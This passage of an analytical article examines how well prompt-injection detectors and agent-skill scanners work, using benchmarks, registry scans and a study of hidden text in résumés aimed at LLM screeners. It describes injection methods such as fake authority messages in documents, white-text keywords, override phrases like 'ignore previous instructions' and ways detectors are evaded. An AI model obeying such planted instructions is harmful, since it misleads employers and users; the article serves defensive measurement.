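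Detection rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA attacks ask the model to carry out a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%. A dashboard relying on one of those others would show only a small share of these attacks.

### Long documents

Most benchmark attacks sit in short texts. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hides them in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It contains 100 generated documents for each of four tasks: reviewing academic papers, screening résumés, reviewing code and summarising email threads. The attacks are written to look as if they come from someone with authority, such as a message in a submitted paper, supposedly from the conference organisers, telling the reviewer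 to accept it.

The first version of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, flagged at most 4% of the harmless documents in any task. It missed 37% of the attacks in code reviews, 42% in résumés, 62% in papers and 98% in emails. With 100 documents per task, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the miss rates for code reviews and résumés may not really differ, but those for code reviews and emails do. If 100 such attacks arrived in code reviews and 100 in emails, the dashboard would show 63 in code reviews and 2 in emails, and a reader could wrongly conclude that attackers preferred code reviews.

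Two of the nine detectors flagged every document, attacked or not, and two flagged none. All four were useless on these documents because their sensitivity equals their false positive rate, and the Rogan–Gladen correction fails in that case.

Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the attacks but flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of harmless tool outputs. The two studies may have used different settings, which could explain part of the gap, but a customer could not have predicted either result from the other.

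### One threshold on changing traffic

Operators often choose a threshold once and leave it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) imitated this with the second version of ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless stand-alone prompts, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of text.

The share of missed attacks ranged from 1%, for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks, to 97%, for the smaller one on instructions hidden in documents. Those instructions told the model to change how it answered, for instance by replying in emoji or in another language. Even on the stand-alone prompts used to set the thresholds, the detectors missed between 53% and 84% of attacks. False positive rates also varied. ProtectAI's detector, tuned to flag 1% of harmless prompts, flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables.

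A change in attackers' goals can move a detection count as much as a change in the number of attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of scams and misinformation hidden in documents, but 69% of hidden instructions that changed the model's behaviour. If attackers sent 100 attacks of the first kind one month and 100 of the second kind the next, detections would fall from about 78 to about 31.

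Biswas emphasises how confident the detectors were when they missed attacks. On average, they put the probability that a missed attack was harmless at 0.99 or higher. Most of this follows from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than about 0.97. Still, an operator who runs one of these detectors at a threshold of 0.5 and looks for misses among items that score 0.4 will not find these attacks, because they score near zero, like ordinary traffic.

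A standard calibration test can also hide missed attacks. It checks whether, for example, about 20% of the items that score 0.2 are attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on hidden scams, the average error was 0.06 over all items, which looks good, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. Harmless items outnumbered the attacks by more than ten to one and mostly had correct low scores, so they dominated the average.

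Missed attacks would matter less if the model behind the filter ignored them. Biswas therefore gave the hidden instructions to two small open models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with no other defence in place. About 43% of the attacks worked on the 3-billion model and 41% on the 7-billion model. The models almost never behaved as the attacks intended when the documents contained no attack.

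With ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2, attacks worked 38% to 44% of the time when missed and 37% to 46% when caught. The confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate difference, but nothing suggests that the missed attacks were weaker. These two detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

Larger and newer models also obey hidden instructions. Without any detector, Liu and colleagues got GPT-5.6 to produce the output their attacker wanted in 61% of cases, averaged over the four tasks. When the document contained no attack, the model produced that output by coincidence in 8% of cases.

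### Why a high AUROC can mean mostly false alerts

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the log of an agent's tool calls after a session and judge whether an injection hijacked it. The detector that raised about twelve false alerts for every true one has an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so 0.879 sounds good despite the many false alerts.

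But that chance is for one attack against one harmless item. At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 harmless sessions for each attack. If each has a 12.1% chance of scoring higher than the attack, about six of them will on average. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it is the same at any prevalence.

The researchers chose a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless sessions. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, that makes about 15 caught attacks and 188 false alerts, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Another of their detectors, with an AUROC of 0.936, caught only 68% of the attacks but raised about three false alerts for each true one. Its precision was about three times as high as the first detector's, although their AUROCs differed by less than 0.06.

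Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The first detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. The published precision of 0.076 comes from a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives.

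New tools can cause a detector to raise many false alerts. To simulate tools that were new to the detector, the researchers hid all the tool names at test time. The false positive rate of the detector with the higher AUROC rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them attacks, false alerts would rise from about 44 to about 720. An operator who had just connected the agent to new tools could mistake this increase for a wave of attacks.

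The detectors trained on one benchmark, AgentDrift, did no better than chance on another, AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them, a simple classifier based on which words appear, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, and the same method scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. Each time, the classifier had learned how the benchmark's makers wrote their data. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

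One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it was trained on neither benchmark. With an open model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but at 2% prevalence its own decision rule would still raise about nine false alerts for each true one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, it would raise about two false alerts per true one on AgentDojo and about seventeen on AgentDrift.

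### Three scanners on one registry

Labelled tests measure sensitivity on attacks that somebody chose, whereas public registries of skills show how detectors behave on items that nobody selected for a test. A skill is an add-on for an AI agent, made up of a file of instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts and other files. When a task fits the skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them, which may mean running commands or sending messages. ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

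The scanners that check skills are a fair stand-in for AI content filters. They use rules, classifiers and language models to inspect material, mostly plain text, that will enter an AI system's context, and return a verdict on each item. Registries publish several scanners' verdicts on the same items, so outsiders can compare them. Skill scanners are an imperfect substitute because skills are supposed to contain instructions, so instructions alone don't indicate an attack, and because some scanners look mainly for malicious code.

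*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines over a skill's files. A static analyser searches for risky patterns such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and the access they require are risky.

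At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner raised a flag, and all three agreed on just 468. Before reading this as pure disagreement, one should look at how often each scanner flags anything:

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 32,856 (48.7%) | 75.3% | 6.8% |
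| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 4,434 (6.6%) | 12.0% | 12.6% |

SkillSpector flags so many skills that the other scanners could not have flagged most of them too. Even if every VirusTotal and static-analysis flag had fallen on a different SkillSpector-flagged skill, SkillSpector would still be the only scanner to flag about 23,000 skills. The actual number is 26,527, so the 81.9% mainly reflects the scanners' very different flag rates.

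VirusTotal and the static analyser are a better test of agreement because they flag similar numbers of skills. Between them they flagged 9,073 skills, and both flagged 586 of those (6.5%). All three scanners agreed on 468 skills, compared with about 167 expected if they had flagged skills independently at the same rates, but 468 is still a small fraction of what any one of them flagged.

"Suspicious" and "malicious" in the table are ClawHub's verdicts. It called 25,504 skills suspicious, meaning that someone should review them before trusting them, and 206 malicious. SkillSpector leads on the suspicious skills and VirusTotal on the malicious ones. An operator with only SkillSpector would report that half the registry is risky, most often because skills ask for more access than they need. For the same skills on the same day, an operator with only VirusTotal would report that 8% of the registry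 is risky, mostly because of infected files or links to disreputable sites.

The percentages in the last two columns are not sensitivities, because the verdicts come from an automated review that uses the three scanners' results as part of its input. A language model does this review in nearly all cases. The verdicts and the scanners' results are therefore very likely related. But 24.3% of the skills that ClawHub called malicious had no flag from any scanner, and the review reached those verdicts from other information, such as where the skill came from.

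### What reviewers found among the unflagged skills

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined a later snapshot of ClawHub and also had people check a sample. An LLM-based scanner, a static analyser and VirusTotal had all judged the snapshot's 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, and all three flagged 446. The largest group, 15,874 skills, was flagged only by the LLM-based scanner.

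They could match only 276 of these skills exactly, file by file, to an archived copy. From this pool they drew 180, including 100 that no scanner had flagged. Two reviewers with software security experience judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the whole pool:

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
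|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 5% | 75% |

The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37 of 154. The published rates imply that about 107 of the pool's 276 skills deserved a flag, so the three scanners together missed about a third of those. The LLM-based scanner alone missed 39%, so adding the other two raised sensitivity by only about four percentage points, from 61% to 65%.

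The number of flagged skills in the pool, 122, is not far from the true figure of 107, but only because about 52 false alarms happened to offset the 37 misses.

The study doesn't support applying the 24% to all 37,842 unflagged skills in the snapshot, which would give about 9,000 overlooked problems. A skill entered the pool only if its current version matched a copy archived in March, so the pool leaves out every skill added or updated later. The reviewers also used a broad standard, flagging a skill for any definite concern that deserved human review, including risks to privacy or money, and not only for malice.

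### The same scanner on different marketplaces

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared skill marketplaces in *Context Matters*. The marketplaces' own scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Most of the twofold gap between ClawHub and Skills.sh came from their use of different scanners, so it doesn't show that ClawHub is twice as dangerous. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on both, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. A classifier they built on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%.

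Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 Skills.sh skills, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five. Again, scanners that flag a lot limit how much agreement is possible. The GPT-5.3 classifier also flagged a third of the skills that Cisco flagged, but Cisco flagged only a tenth of the skills that the classifier flagged.

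The researchers then sampled 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had rated as high risk, and had a language model compare each skill with the software project that contained it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious in that context. The project can explain a flag, since a skill may run commands because it belongs to a tool for running commands.

That figure is probably too low, since the model read only excerpts of each project and a careful attacker can make a project look respectable. Two researchers also inspected a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects harmless. By the rule of three, up to about one in six could still be malicious.

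Xiong and Zhang's reviewers judged whether each flagged skill deserved a human look, and thought that between half and three quarters of each scanner's flags were justified. Holzbauer and colleagues' method judged whether the skill's project seemed malicious, and upheld one flag in two hundred. The studies cover different marketplaces, but they also used different standards for a correct flag. A scanner's precision therefore depends heavily on what its operator counts as correct, and a published figure means little without that definition.

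*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for the same kind of item. It merges thirteen public sources into 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious, and tests three scanners on sources held back from training. SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, caught none of the 839 malicious skills in those sources, and Cisco's scanner caught 2.5%. Both flagged about 1% or fewer of the 545 harmless skills. These two scanners received only each skill's main instruction text, without scripts, so the results understate what they can do with a whole skill.

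SkillFortify, the third scanner, caught 25.3% of the malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. A detector like this would flag fewer items if malicious skills replaced harmless ones, and the drop would look like an improvement on the dashboard.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own classifiers, which failed in the opposite way to PIGuard on AgentDojo. The best one flagged 9.4% of harmless skills in a random test split. On skills from sources it had not been trained on, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A classifier can keep its sensitivity high on new sources by flagging much of what is unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful.

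### Using a benchmark sensitivity on live traffic

Suppose an operator runs PIGuard, and a reviewer confirms 600 real attacks among its flags. If PIGuard catches the same share of attacks as it did on BIPIA, 631 attacks arrived. At its τ-bench sensitivity the total would be about 1,140, and at its AgentDojo sensitivity about 28,600. If the Horizon-Labs detector had caught the 600 attacks, the totals would be about 1,590, 600 and 730, in the same order. The highest estimate is 45 times the lowest for PIGuard and 2.7 times the lowest for Horizon-Labs. An operator could plan around the smaller range, but the true total could fall outside it because live traffic may resemble none of the three benchmarks.

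Benchmarks are better at revealing a blind spot than at ruling one out. Prompt Guard's 98% miss rate on long emails is a good reason to disregard a low count of email attacks from that detector. However, PIGuard's 95% score on BIPIA doesn't justify trusting a low count from an agent's tool outputs. A benchmark can also cast doubt on a published ranking of attack types by showing that one type is much easier to catch than another.

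A published sensitivity is most useful when the test resembles the deployment. An operator needs to know whether the tester used the threshold that customers run, and whether the attacks appeared in the kind of text the filter will inspect. A score on chat prompts is weak evidence of how well a filter will screen tool outputs. The operator also needs to know whether the detector was trained on data from the same source as the test data, but few developers publish enough to check.

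*Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends testing detectors on the agent's own tool outputs. The false positive rate is easier to measure than sensitivity, because it requires only harmless outputs and does not depend on what attackers do. To measure sensitivity, the operator has to plant attacks in those outputs. The measured sensitivity holds for the kinds of attack planted, and attackers who adapt to a detector lower its sensitivity.

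## Hidden prompts in résumés: a count whose misses were audited

Planted attacks show how a detector handles attacks that testers thought of. Finding out how it handles real ones requires searching live material, including what the detector passed, and few people have done this. Job applications are an exception. Many employers use language models to sort résumés, and some applicants hide text in theirs for the software to read, for example in white type on a white page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a hiring platform. They ran two detectors on part of the collection and then checked samples by hand, including résumés that neither detector had flagged.

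The résumés form two sets. The matching set contains 83,277 résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The tracking set contains 113,405 résumés from systems employers use to store applications, dated July 2019 to December 2025.

Zhang and colleagues count any hidden text meant to sway automated screening as an injection. This includes both commands such as "ignore previous instructions" and hidden lists of skills, which contain no instruction. Most of what they found would not count under the usual, narrower definition.

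### How the two detectors work

One detector, which they call the Hybrid Cascade Detector, works from the layout of the PDF. It first applies four rules to every piece of text:

- The type is smaller than 4 points.
- The text colour is almost the same as the background, at a distance below 15 on the scale of red, green and blue values.
- The area looks nearly uniform once rendered.
- Visible ink covers less than 1.5% of the area.

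About 2% of résumés break at least one rule, and the rest are treated as harmless. GPT-5 then receives only the suspicious excerpts and classifies each as attempted manipulation or an accident, such as a watermark fragment left by a file converter.

The other, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages together with the text that a program extracts from the file, and asks which text is missing from the pictures and whether the hiding looks deliberate. Because it has no fixed rules, it can notice a hiding method that nobody had foreseen. But it loses track in long documents and sometimes reports that plainly visible text is hidden. It also costs 134 times as much per résumé as the layout detector, so the researchers used only the layout detector on the whole collection.

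Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 résumés in the matching set. For most of the others the image detector ran out of time, mainly on unusually long documents. The researchers then checked samples from each group by hand:

| Which detector flagged it | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed | Real injections, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
| Layout detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
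| Image detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | unknown |

The researchers confirmed a flag only if the text existed where the detector had reported it, was nearly or completely invisible to a reader, and was a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The last condition is a guess about intent. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, acknowledged that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University).

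Scaling up the confirmed injections gives a total of about 724, give or take about 20 because the researchers checked only part of the layout detector's own group. The layout detector raised 793 flags and found 683 of these injections, a precision of 86%. The image detector raised 602 flags and found 558, a precision of 93%.

The layout detector raised 2,030 flags on all 196,682 résumés, which gives the study's headline figure of about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some injections, but it also raises false alarms. Among the 62,029 résumés, it raised 793 flags, of which about 110 were false alarms, and missed 41 injections that the image detector caught. Hand-checking found 724 injections, so 793 is a lower bound only if the two detectors together missed at least about 70 more. Removing false alarms at the same rate from the whole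 collection leaves about 1,750 injections, or 0.9%. This estimate assumes the layout detector was equally precise in the tracking set, where the researchers made no hand checks.

### Estimating the misses from the overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and fishing again. If they mark 100 fish and a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably took a fifth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 500. The method is called capture–recapture, and its simplest formula bears the names of Lincoln and Petersen:

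total = first catch × second catch ÷ number caught both times

Two detectors that inspect the same résumés can provide the two samples for a capture-recapture estimate. The layout detector caught 683 real injections, the image detector caught 558, and both caught 517, so the estimated total is 683 × 558 ÷ 517 ≈ 737. Together they found 724, which leaves about 13 that both missed.

The layout detector flagged 517 of the 558 injections that the image detector found, or 93%. If it does equally well on the injections the image detector missed, its overall sensitivity is 93%. By the same reasoning, the image detector's sensitivity is 76%. Both detectors would then miss 7% of 24% of all injections, or fewer than 2 in 100.

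Without the hand checks, the estimate would be too high, because false alarms enlarge each catch without adding to the overlap. Putting the raw flags into the formula gives 793 × 602 ÷ 517 = 923.

In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) used capture–recapture on phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They compared two lists of reported sites over 80 days. The lists had caught about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks of 256 internet addresses from which the scams operated, so how complete the lists look depends on what one counts. Weaver and Collins also warned that a list may favour certain kinds of phishing site, which is a problem for the capture–recapture formula.

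### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that the two detectors catch real injections independently, meaning that an injection caught by one is no more or less likely to be caught by the other.

Suppose there are 1,000 injections. Half are in tiny white type, and each of two detectors catches 90% of those. The other half use a subtler method, and each detector catches 10%. Within each half, the detectors err independently. Each detector catches 450 + 50 = 500 injections, and they catch 405 + 5 = 410 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 500 × 500 ÷ 410, or about 610. The detectors found 590 between them, so an operator would conclude that they missed about 20, when they actually missed 410.

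This happens because both detectors tend to catch the easy injections, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce. The formula's estimate equals the true total times the product of the two sensitivities, divided by the share of injections that both detectors catch. When the detectors tend to catch the same injections, that share is larger than the product, so the estimate is too low. If each detector specialised in what the other missed, the estimate would be too high.

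The two résumé detectors probably miss some of the same hidden text. Both look for text that a program can extract and a reader cannot see, and both use GPT-5 to classify whether the hiding was deliberate. If GPT-5 misclassifies a certain kind of hidden skills list as a template leftover, both detectors will miss it. Their errors are not identical, though, because the layout detector also uses fixed rules that the image detector lacks.

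Both detectors may be unable to see some injections. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times story, mentions a candidate who hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo. Both detectors start from the text on the page, so they would probably never examine such code. Injections of this kind change neither detector's count nor the overlap, so the formula would return 737 whether there were none or 5,000. The estimate of 13 misses therefore covers only the kinds of injection that both detectors have some chance of catching.

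### Two detectors and no ground truth

The capture–recapture estimate still needed people to confirm the flags. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who is ill. Their method needs as many observed numbers as unknown ones.

Two tests on one population sort people into four groups: positive on both, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither. Given the total, only three of the four counts are independent, which is too few to estimate the five unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and false positive rate). A second population adds three more and only one new unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six independent counts and six unknowns.

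The method assumes that the two populations differ in prevalence, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests err independently among the ill and among the healthy. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, which may be related. The tests had been given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The method estimated the prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study had also measured the miss rates directly in 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis and found 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well there.

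This method would work much less well on the résumés. Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors only on the matching set, so an analyst would have to split that set into two populations, perhaps earlier and later months. But the layout detector's monthly flag rate stayed between 0.8% and 1.6%, whereas the rates at the school and the sanatorium differed by a factor of 27. The solution divides by the difference between the two populations' flag rates, so random variation would dominate when that difference is small. Both detectors also rely on GPT-5, which would bias the result, as it does with capture–recapture.

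### What a clean sample of 100 shows

The researchers' check of unflagged résumés avoids the independence problem because a person can find hidden text regardless of why the detectors missed it. They drew 100 at random from the 61,151 that neither detector had flagged, compared the full extracted text of each with the rendered page, and found nothing hidden. They took this to suggest that "false negatives are rare".

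How much a clean sample shows depends on how likely it was to occur by luck. If a share p of the unflagged résumés contains an injection, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is (1 − p)^100, which is 37% for a share of 1%, 13% for 2%, and just under 5% for 3%. By the usual 95% standard, the audit rules out shares of about 3% or more, but not smaller ones.

The rule of three generalizes this calculation. For n clean checks, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

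Three per cent of the 61,151 résumés is about 1,800 missed injections, compared with the 724 that the detectors found. The audit is compatible with the capture–recapture estimate of 13 misses, which would mean that the detectors together catch 98% of injections. It is also compatible with a combined sensitivity of 29% and a true prevalence of about 4%. The 1,800 is an upper limit, not a best guess, but smaller numbers of misses are plausible. If the detectors had missed 600 injections, nearly as many as they found, the audit sample would still have contained none of them more than a third of the time.

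The researchers' phrase is right in that misses are rare among unflagged résumés. But the sample is too small to show that misses are rare compared with the injections found, which an operator needs to know to estimate the detector's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not claim zero false negatives" and that exact recall would require reviewing every unflagged résumé. A useful limit would take far less work. Limiting the estimate of misses to a tenth of the injections found, or about 72, would mean showing that fewer than 0.12% of unflagged résumés contain an injection. That would take about 2,500 checks (3 ÷ 0.0012) that find none.

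The audit also left out the 21,248 résumés that the image detector failed to process, a quarter of the matching set. The layout detector flagged 993 résumés in the whole set, including 793 that both detectors processed. The other 200 were 0.9% of the résumés left out, compared with a rate of 1.3% among the résumés that both processed. Applicants with long résumés may hide text less often, or the layout detector may find it less often in long documents.

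### What other detectors would have reported

Zhang and colleagues also built a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of them with injections, and ran three general-purpose detectors on it. Besides Prompt Guard, these were PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether a text contains an injection, and DataSentinel, a language model tuned to be sensitive to injected instructions. The published precision and sensitivity imply these dashboards:

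| Detector | Flags | Real injections among them | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 12 | 7 | 7% | 58% |
| Prompt Guard | 11 | 5 | 5% | 45% |
| DataSentinel | more than 9,100 | 87 | 87% | 0.9% |

An operator using DataSentinel would have reported that more than nine in ten résumés were attacks. Operators using the other two detectors would have reported 0.12% and 0.11%. They might have taken the similar figures as confirmation, although both are about a ninth of the true rate of 1%.

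Prompt Guard missed 95% of the injections here, compared with 42% of the instructions planted in résumés in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The rate is probably higher here because most of the hidden text was not an instruction. As plain text, a hidden list of programming languages reads just like an honest one, and only the page shows that it is hidden. If about a tenth of the 100 injections were commands, as in the matching set overall, the 7 that PromptArmor caught could be most of the commands.

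The test set favours the researchers' own two detectors, because its 100 injections were all ones that both had flagged. Their sensitivity on the set would be 100% by construction, and an injection that only Prompt Guard could recognise could not be among the 100. It could, however, be among the 9,900 "harmless" résumés, which came from the pool that neither of the researchers' detectors had flagged. Prompt Guard raised 6 false alarms there and PromptArmor 5. Some of these may have been injections that the researchers' detectors had missed, which could have been checked by reading at most eleven résumés.

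The measured rate depends as much on what counts as an injection as on the detector. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a monitoring system at the job site Indeed, where a language model reads the extracted text of 5% of the résumés that arrive each day. From its flags, they estimate that at least 0.01% of résumés contain injections, about a hundredth of hireEZ's figure. The model is instructed to look for keyword stuffing, but it receives only text, so it can't tell which keywords are hidden. Counting only commands lowers hireEZ's rate to about 0.11% in the matching set and 0.04% in the tracking set, which explains most of the gap. The remaining difference, a factor of between 4 and 11, could come from different applicants or from what each detector misses.

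At the other extreme, Dodds (2025), in *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?*, reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés that its new AI system scans, and in a "single digit percentage" of résumés overall. Not all hidden text is an attempt at manipulation. At hireEZ, the four layout rules alone flagged about 2% of résumés, and GPT-5 judged a large share of those to be accidental.

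### A falling rate and a rising number

In the tracking set, the layout detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in each half-year from late 2019 to the end of 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching set, the rate fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. With some 5,000 résumés a month, a true rate of 1% would produce monthly rates from about 0.7% to 1.3% by chance, so a single month's rate is weak evidence of a change, but the rate declined in both sets.

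The number of injected résumés rose while the rate fell, because hireEZ's matching product handled far more résumés. Kingery reports that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Because the rate fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Most of that growth probably came from greater use of the product, since applications through LinkedIn rose by only a little over 45% in a year, according to Fortune (2025). Journal de l'Économie's *CV piégés* misreported the sevenfold rise in the number as a 700% increase in prevalence, when the measured prevalence had fallen. The wording of the study's abstract makes this mistake easy, since it describes a noticeable rise in prevalence "over the past one to two years". That fits 2024, but by late 2025 the rate in the tracking set had returned to its pre-2024 level.

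Zhang and colleagues ran the same version of one detector over all the résumés, so a detector update can't explain the rise or the fall. The detector's sensitivity could still have changed if applicants changed how they hid text.

This is an unlikely explanation for the rise in 2024. To produce a jump from 0.7% to 1.2% with no change in applicants' behaviour, the detector would have had to be only about 60% as sensitive to the older résumés, and there is no obvious reason why white text from 2021 should be harder to find. Fortune (2024) also provides evidence independent of the detector, reporting in December 2024 that the old trick of adding keywords in white type had resurfaced as applicants tried to get past automated screening.

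The researchers' explanation for the rise is less convincing than their evidence that it happened. They suggest that applicants learned about prompt injection from publicity about the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and a security organisation's ranking of prompt injection as the top threat to language-model applications. But those applicants would presumably have written commands to a chatbot, and 95.7% of the injections in the tracking set were hidden professional content. Keyword stuffing is older than chatbots, and the study found it in résumés from 2019. A better explanation seems to be that more applicants believed software would read their résumés first.

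Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 2025 decline came from applicants becoming more cautious as employers learned to look for hidden text. More hidden text evading the detector would produce the same figures. If the detector's sensitivity was 93% in 2024, a drop to 52% would account for the whole decline with just as many applicants hiding text. Such a drop is possible because the detector's size and colour rules use fixed thresholds. Five-point type in a grey just far enough from white evades both rules, and an applicant's PDF tool might produce it by chance.

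The recruiters, companies and candidates interviewed for The Star's story said the chatbot trick took off in 2025, whereas the researchers found that hireEZ's rate was falling that year. Recruiters' impressions are a poor guide to rates, because recruiters notice how many cases they see rather than what share of résumés those cases make up, and they look harder once a trick is in the news. Both accounts could also be true if commands became more common while hidden keywords, which are far more numerous, declined. Commands did make up 9.5% of injections in the matching set, the more recent of the two, and 4.3% in the tracking set.

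The matching set allows a partial test. The researchers could take the confirmed injections that the image detector found and calculate what share the layout detector also flagged in earlier and later months. The overall share was 93%. A decline in that share would point to evasion of the layout rules, while a steady share would make caution more plausible, though applicants could still have moved to tricks that neither detector catches. A change in who applied is a less likely explanation for the decline. In the tracking set, the rates for different levels of education and experience all lay between about 0.6% and 1.1%, so even a large shift between those groups would hardly halve the overall rate.

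### Hidden keywords and hidden commands

Hidden professional content, mainly lists of skills, accounts for over 90% of the injections the study found. It outnumbers commands by 9.5 to 1 in the matching set and 22 to 1 in the tracking set. Commands could actually be more common only if the layout detector were more than 9.5 times as likely to catch hidden keywords as hidden commands in the matching set, and more than 22 times as likely in the tracking set.

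This detector seems unlikely to miss commands more often than keywords. Its rules check size, colour and ink, which don't depend on what the words mean. At the second stage, GPT-5 probably recognises "rate this candidate 10/10" as manipulation more readily than a stray list of software tools, so the detector should catch a larger share of the commands. False alarms could inflate the share of keywords, because invisible footer text is more likely to be mistaken for professional content than for a command. But even if every false alarm in the matching set were counted as a keyword case, removing them would lower the keyword share only from 90.5% to about 89%.

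The ranking is therefore sound for text hidden on the page. It does not cover commands in photo data or in plain sight, which the detector was not built to find. Kingery describes the 1% as résumés containing "hidden instructions", but commands appeared in only about 0.07% of the whole collection.

Augey and colleagues report the opposite order at Indeed, where direct commands were the most common attack they found in real résumés. Their examples came from filters that read text, which find commands more easily than hidden keywords. The two rankings could therefore disagree even if applicants to both companies used the same mix of attacks.

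Zhang and colleagues also report that they saw none of the machine-optimised injections that academic papers study, and conclude that real attackers rely on readable text. Those injections often look like gibberish to people. The layout rules would pick one up if it were in white type, but GPT-5 might well classify it as stray text from a file converter rather than an attack. If that happened every time, the count would be zero however many applicants had used such injections.

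## Published threat reports: trends and category rankings

Zhang and colleagues ran one version of one detector over six years of résumés, so a detector update can't explain their trend. Threat reports usually count what a company's products flagged as the traffic arrived, and readers seldom learn whether the detector or the set of customers changed over the period covered.

In 2026, Google, Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint each published findings on prompt injection outside the laboratory. All four sell products marketed as protection against it, so public concern helps their business. That is a reason to look closely at how they counted, though Google found mostly pranks and amateur experiments.

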